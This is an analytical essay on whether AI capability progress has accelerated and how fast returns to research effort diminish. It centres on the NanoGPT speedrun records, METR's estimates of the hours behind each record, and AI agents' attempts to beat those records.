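Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger evidence because it tested how well each candidate trend forecast later results. On three of four measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

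The steeper trend counts against the 2023 model more than any saturated benchmark does. As with speedruns, the model's equation doesn't allow for a change of trend, so a forecaster who relied on it in early 2024 would have had no warning. The change doesn't refute the model's estimate of how often single records jump, because a trend can steepen without any such jumps.

The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up in the same way.

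## Do record data show how fast returns to research effort diminish?

The decay exponent β describes how much successive records improve on each other, but not how much work each record took or how long people waited for it. Suppose each new record in a community cuts the record time by 2% and takes 40 hours of work. A few years later, each cuts it by 1% and takes 20 hours. The gain per record has halved, but a 1% cut still takes 20 hours, so returns to effort have not diminished. If the community now also works twice as many hours a year, it makes twice as much progress a year.

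A new record on an AI benchmark may come from a better algorithm, better data or more computation, and a company can buy computation without doing any new research. The benchmark β of −0.573 is therefore not an estimate of returns to research.

### Jones's law and excess effort

Economists usually study this question with a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In a simple form, it is

growth rate of A = R × A^(−k)

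where A is the level of technology, R is the research effort at that moment, and k describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If k is 0, the next 1% always costs the same. If k is 1, it costs twice as much once A has doubled.

Erdil and Sevilla considered whether this law could explain the power law in speedrunning. They conjectured that a game may at first attract far more effort than its difficulty calls for, which they call a "resource overhang". Under a law like Jones's, improvements could follow a power law while this excess lasts and shrink exponentially afterwards. If AI benchmarks don't start with this excess, improvements on them might follow a different pattern than in games.

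The researchers came to doubt the explanation because the law was a poor fit when they applied it directly to the speedrunning data. They report this in one sentence, without figures. The law needs a measure of effort, which speedrun.com doesn't supply, so the poor fit may be due as much to the missing data as to the law.

### Counting attempts

Yin and Wang counted attempts, which comes closer to measuring effort. In all nine of their domains, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, n, but faster than ln n. Most of the attempts came during a few very long waits between records.

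Their model mixes fresh starts (radical resets) with changes to one component of the current best (incremental refinements). Resets alone would give only ln n records. Refinements raise the total to roughly n/ln n in the long run, whatever the mix, as long as some attempts are refinements.

In the model, records become harder to set, but only slowly. The chance that an attempt sets a record falls by roughly half between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th. If attempts were draws from a fixed distribution, it would fall by a factor of 100.

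The evidence for AI is thinner than the total of 6.8 million attempts suggests. The 385 AI tasks have 10,439 results, or about 27 each. These come from Papers with Code, so failed ideas that were never published don't count as attempts. Attempts also vary in how much work they take, and counting records ignores the size of each improvement.

Yin and Wang also found that differences between tasks in the same domain grow over time instead of averaging out. This happens because early bursts of records lead to more records, and early stalls lead to longer stalls. Even a long series of records on one task is therefore weak evidence about how records on another will progress.

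### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest thing to a direct test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists its rules and records. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed stream of text. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training, where a lower loss means better predictions. Contestants may change almost everything else, including how much of the text they use. Because the hardware, data and target are fixed, any speedup has to come from better algorithms or code.

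The NanoGPT contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By April 2026 it had produced 82 records and the time was about 82 seconds, a 33-fold improvement. The first 41 records removed 95% of the original time, whereas the model fitted to game speedruns implies that the first 50 records in a typical category remove about a third, or half if one allows for occasional large jumps.

Much of this difference comes from the starting point. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, used an AI model to classify the first 77 records by where their main idea came from:

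| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold |

Early contestants were mostly catching up with published research. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by using a newly released software tool for the model's attention mechanism. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, a new rule called Muon for updating a model's weights during training. About a third of the later records introduced one.

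The comparison with games therefore depends on where the count begins. Training time fell by 57% from record 19 to record 82. The game model gives a fall of only 15% to 24% over the same record numbers. If record 19 counts as the first, the model gives 36% to 55%, and the top of that range is close to the actual fall. A game's first listed record can be as arbitrary a starting point as NanoGPT's 45 minutes.

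Records are also an inconsistent unit because contestants decide how many changes to include in each one. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) found that 36 of the first 92 records combined two or more distinct changes. If contestants had submitted these changes separately, the same progress would have produced more records and smaller steps.

The record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months, stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and then dropped by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) is an account of that last drop by the contributor who devised most of the improvements. The contributor doesn't work in AI and had taken up language models as a spare-time project six months earlier. One reader admitted having thought the contest was saturated. The stall probably had more to do with who was taking part than with a shortage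 of ideas.

### What a 1% gain costs

In a later study, METR tried to estimate the missing quantity, the hours of work behind each record. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The time per 1% ranged from about 4 hours for one record to more than 50 for another.

METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. For the six records covered in the interviews, the model's total estimate was more than a third too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. After this correction, records after number 19 took about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. That figure showed no clear rise as the record time halved from three minutes to one and a half, so k in Jones's law is close to 0.

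Before record 19, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, or less than an hour and a half of work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The estimated cost then rose about twelvefold, mostly because contestants ran short of borrowed ideas. Early contestants had used ideas that other researchers had already spent time developing, and METR's estimate leaves out that time, so the rise overstates how fast returns to research effort diminished.

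The estimate of k is much less certain than the flat trend suggests. The AI model's estimates average 13 hours per record and typically vary by about 8 hours. With about 32 records in each half of the series, the two averages would have to differ by roughly 30% to stand out from this variation. A k of 0.6 could therefore go undetected, and at that value each doubling of speed would increase the effort needed for the next 1% improvement by about 50%.

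There are also doubts about the hours themselves:

- The AI model can't see work that left no trace in the code. One contributor recalled 40 hours of reading and experiments for a record that the model put at about 7.
- Its instructions told it that inventions need more exploration than imports. METR's finding that an invented 1% took about eight times as much work as an imported one is therefore partly built in. The instructions also mentioned that later code takes longer to understand, which makes the lack of an upward trend more credible.
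- One of the interviewed contributors spent roughly another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimate leaves out. METR's total for all contestants and all 82 records is only about 1,650 hours.
- People who tried and never set a record don't appear at all. Even successful entries can hide a lot of failure: djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students went through dozens of failed experiments before they took 0.6 seconds off the record.

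If these omissions were the same throughout, correcting for them would raise the estimated effort per 1% improvement without changing the trend. But if failures have become more common, the omissions could hide a rising trend. The two contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. The effort per 1% improvement can therefore stay flat while ideas run out, as long as the people looking for them keep getting better at it.

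Experiments with AI agents measure effort much more precisely. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, including the cost of running the models and the computation for their experiments. The better models found roughly the same gain with each doubling of the money spent, so returns diminished quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 ended about 1.5% ahead of the record and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Returns to one worker's effort can diminish much faster than returns to the whole field's effort, because an agent working alone may exhaust the kinds of improvement it is good at, while a community keeps gaining new members and reading new papers.

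Prime Intellect, a company that sponsors the contest, has published logs of about 10,000 runs by agents in a related competition to reduce the number of training steps. The agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to lower the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Because the logs include failed runs, researchers could use them to plot gains against effort, which they can't do with the human records.

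### Do the steps shrink?

METR found that the average improvement per record had stayed the same since January 2025, at about 1.3% judging by the record times. This conflicts with a power law. One fit posted in an online forum has the training time falling as t^(−0.53) from about record 12 onwards, where t is the record number. On that curve, each record removes about 0.53/t of the time, which is 2.8% at record 19 and 0.65% at record 82.

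Both curves give nearly the same total, so the end of the series can't show which one fits better. They differ in the middle, where they can be compared with the times that *Modded-NanoGPT* lists up to record 41. The table starts both curves at record 19 and gives times in minutes.

| Record | Actual time | Steady steps of 1.32% | Power law, t^(−0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
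| 30 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| 41 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.09 |
| 82 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.45 |

The steady steps fit far better. They have an advantage at record 82, because the figure of 1.32% was calculated from the first and last rows, but the rows in between were not used to calculate it. A power law steep enough to reach 1.36 minutes at record 82 would fit worse in the middle, giving 2.03 minutes at record 41.

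Changes to the timing rules and software after record 21 added about 3% to the same code's measured time. Without them, record 41 would be about 2.28 minutes, which is still closer to what steady steps would give. Small steps are also hard to measure. Records 22 to 25 probably all missed the target loss by about 0.001, and the organisers let them stand.

Neither curve fits the later records. Zanolini and Le list 92 records up to August 2026, when the time was 0.665 minutes, or 40 seconds. Steady steps would have given about 72 seconds and the power law about 77. The last ten records roughly halved the time, almost as large a reduction as the previous 63 had made together. Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system had just lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, so most of this reduction happened within about three months.

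Six of the 91 steps removed more than 20% of the time, and five of these were among the first twelve records. METR found no step above 8% between records 19 and 82, and the published times rule out records 13 to 19, so the sixth must have come after record 82. It resembles the sudden breaks in a few speedrunning categories, which Erdil and Sevilla's model can't represent. METR's estimates of effort stop at record 82, so the effort behind these late gains is unknown. They may have taken unusually little effort, or many more people and machines may have contributed.

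The median step over the whole series is only 1.2%, but a few large steps account for much of the progress. The first ten steps account for 85% of the total time saved, which was bound to happen because the starting time was 45 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage gains alike, they still account for 43% of the total improvement.

### From a small model to frontier training

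The NanoGPT model has about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest models have thousands of times as many, and some improvements matter much more at that size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Together, the innovations raised training efficiency less than tenfold, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the whole field between 2012 and 2023.

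They attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with computation. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In their experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a loose loss target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. They extrapolate that, at 2023 levels of computation, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A contest with a small model and a fixed target can't measure gains that appear only at larger scales, so it may understate progress at the frontier.

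It can also overstate progress, because contestants tune their methods to one target. *Modded-NanoGPT* says some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale. But it reports that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters cost 2.5 times less with the October 2024 code than with the original method. On the small model, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The measures differ slightly, but most of the gain seems to have remained when the model was twelve times as large. Developers have since used Muon to train even larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

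Some tricks are too narrow to transfer. For example, one of METR's agents stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept, but estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas would be acceptable, though most amounted to adjusting settings.

The rate of progress per year depends on the starting point too. The contest's 33-fold gain is about sixfold a year, but it includes the rapid catching up at the start. In separate analyses cited by METR that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019, Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill both found that the computation needed to train such a model has fallen by only about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year. The dollar cost of training GPT-2 has fallen faster, by 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to a note quoted by Willison (2026), but partly because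 hardware became cheaper.

The contest is also completely open, unlike frontier research. Every record's code is public, and the rules encourage contestants to build on each other's unfinished work, whereas the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret. In data-science contests where solutions stayed private, Yin and Wang found that the current record holder's chance of setting another record barely fell as attempts accumulated. For everyone else, it fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made. If AI development works the same way, returns to effort could diminish little for the leading company but steeply for its competitors.
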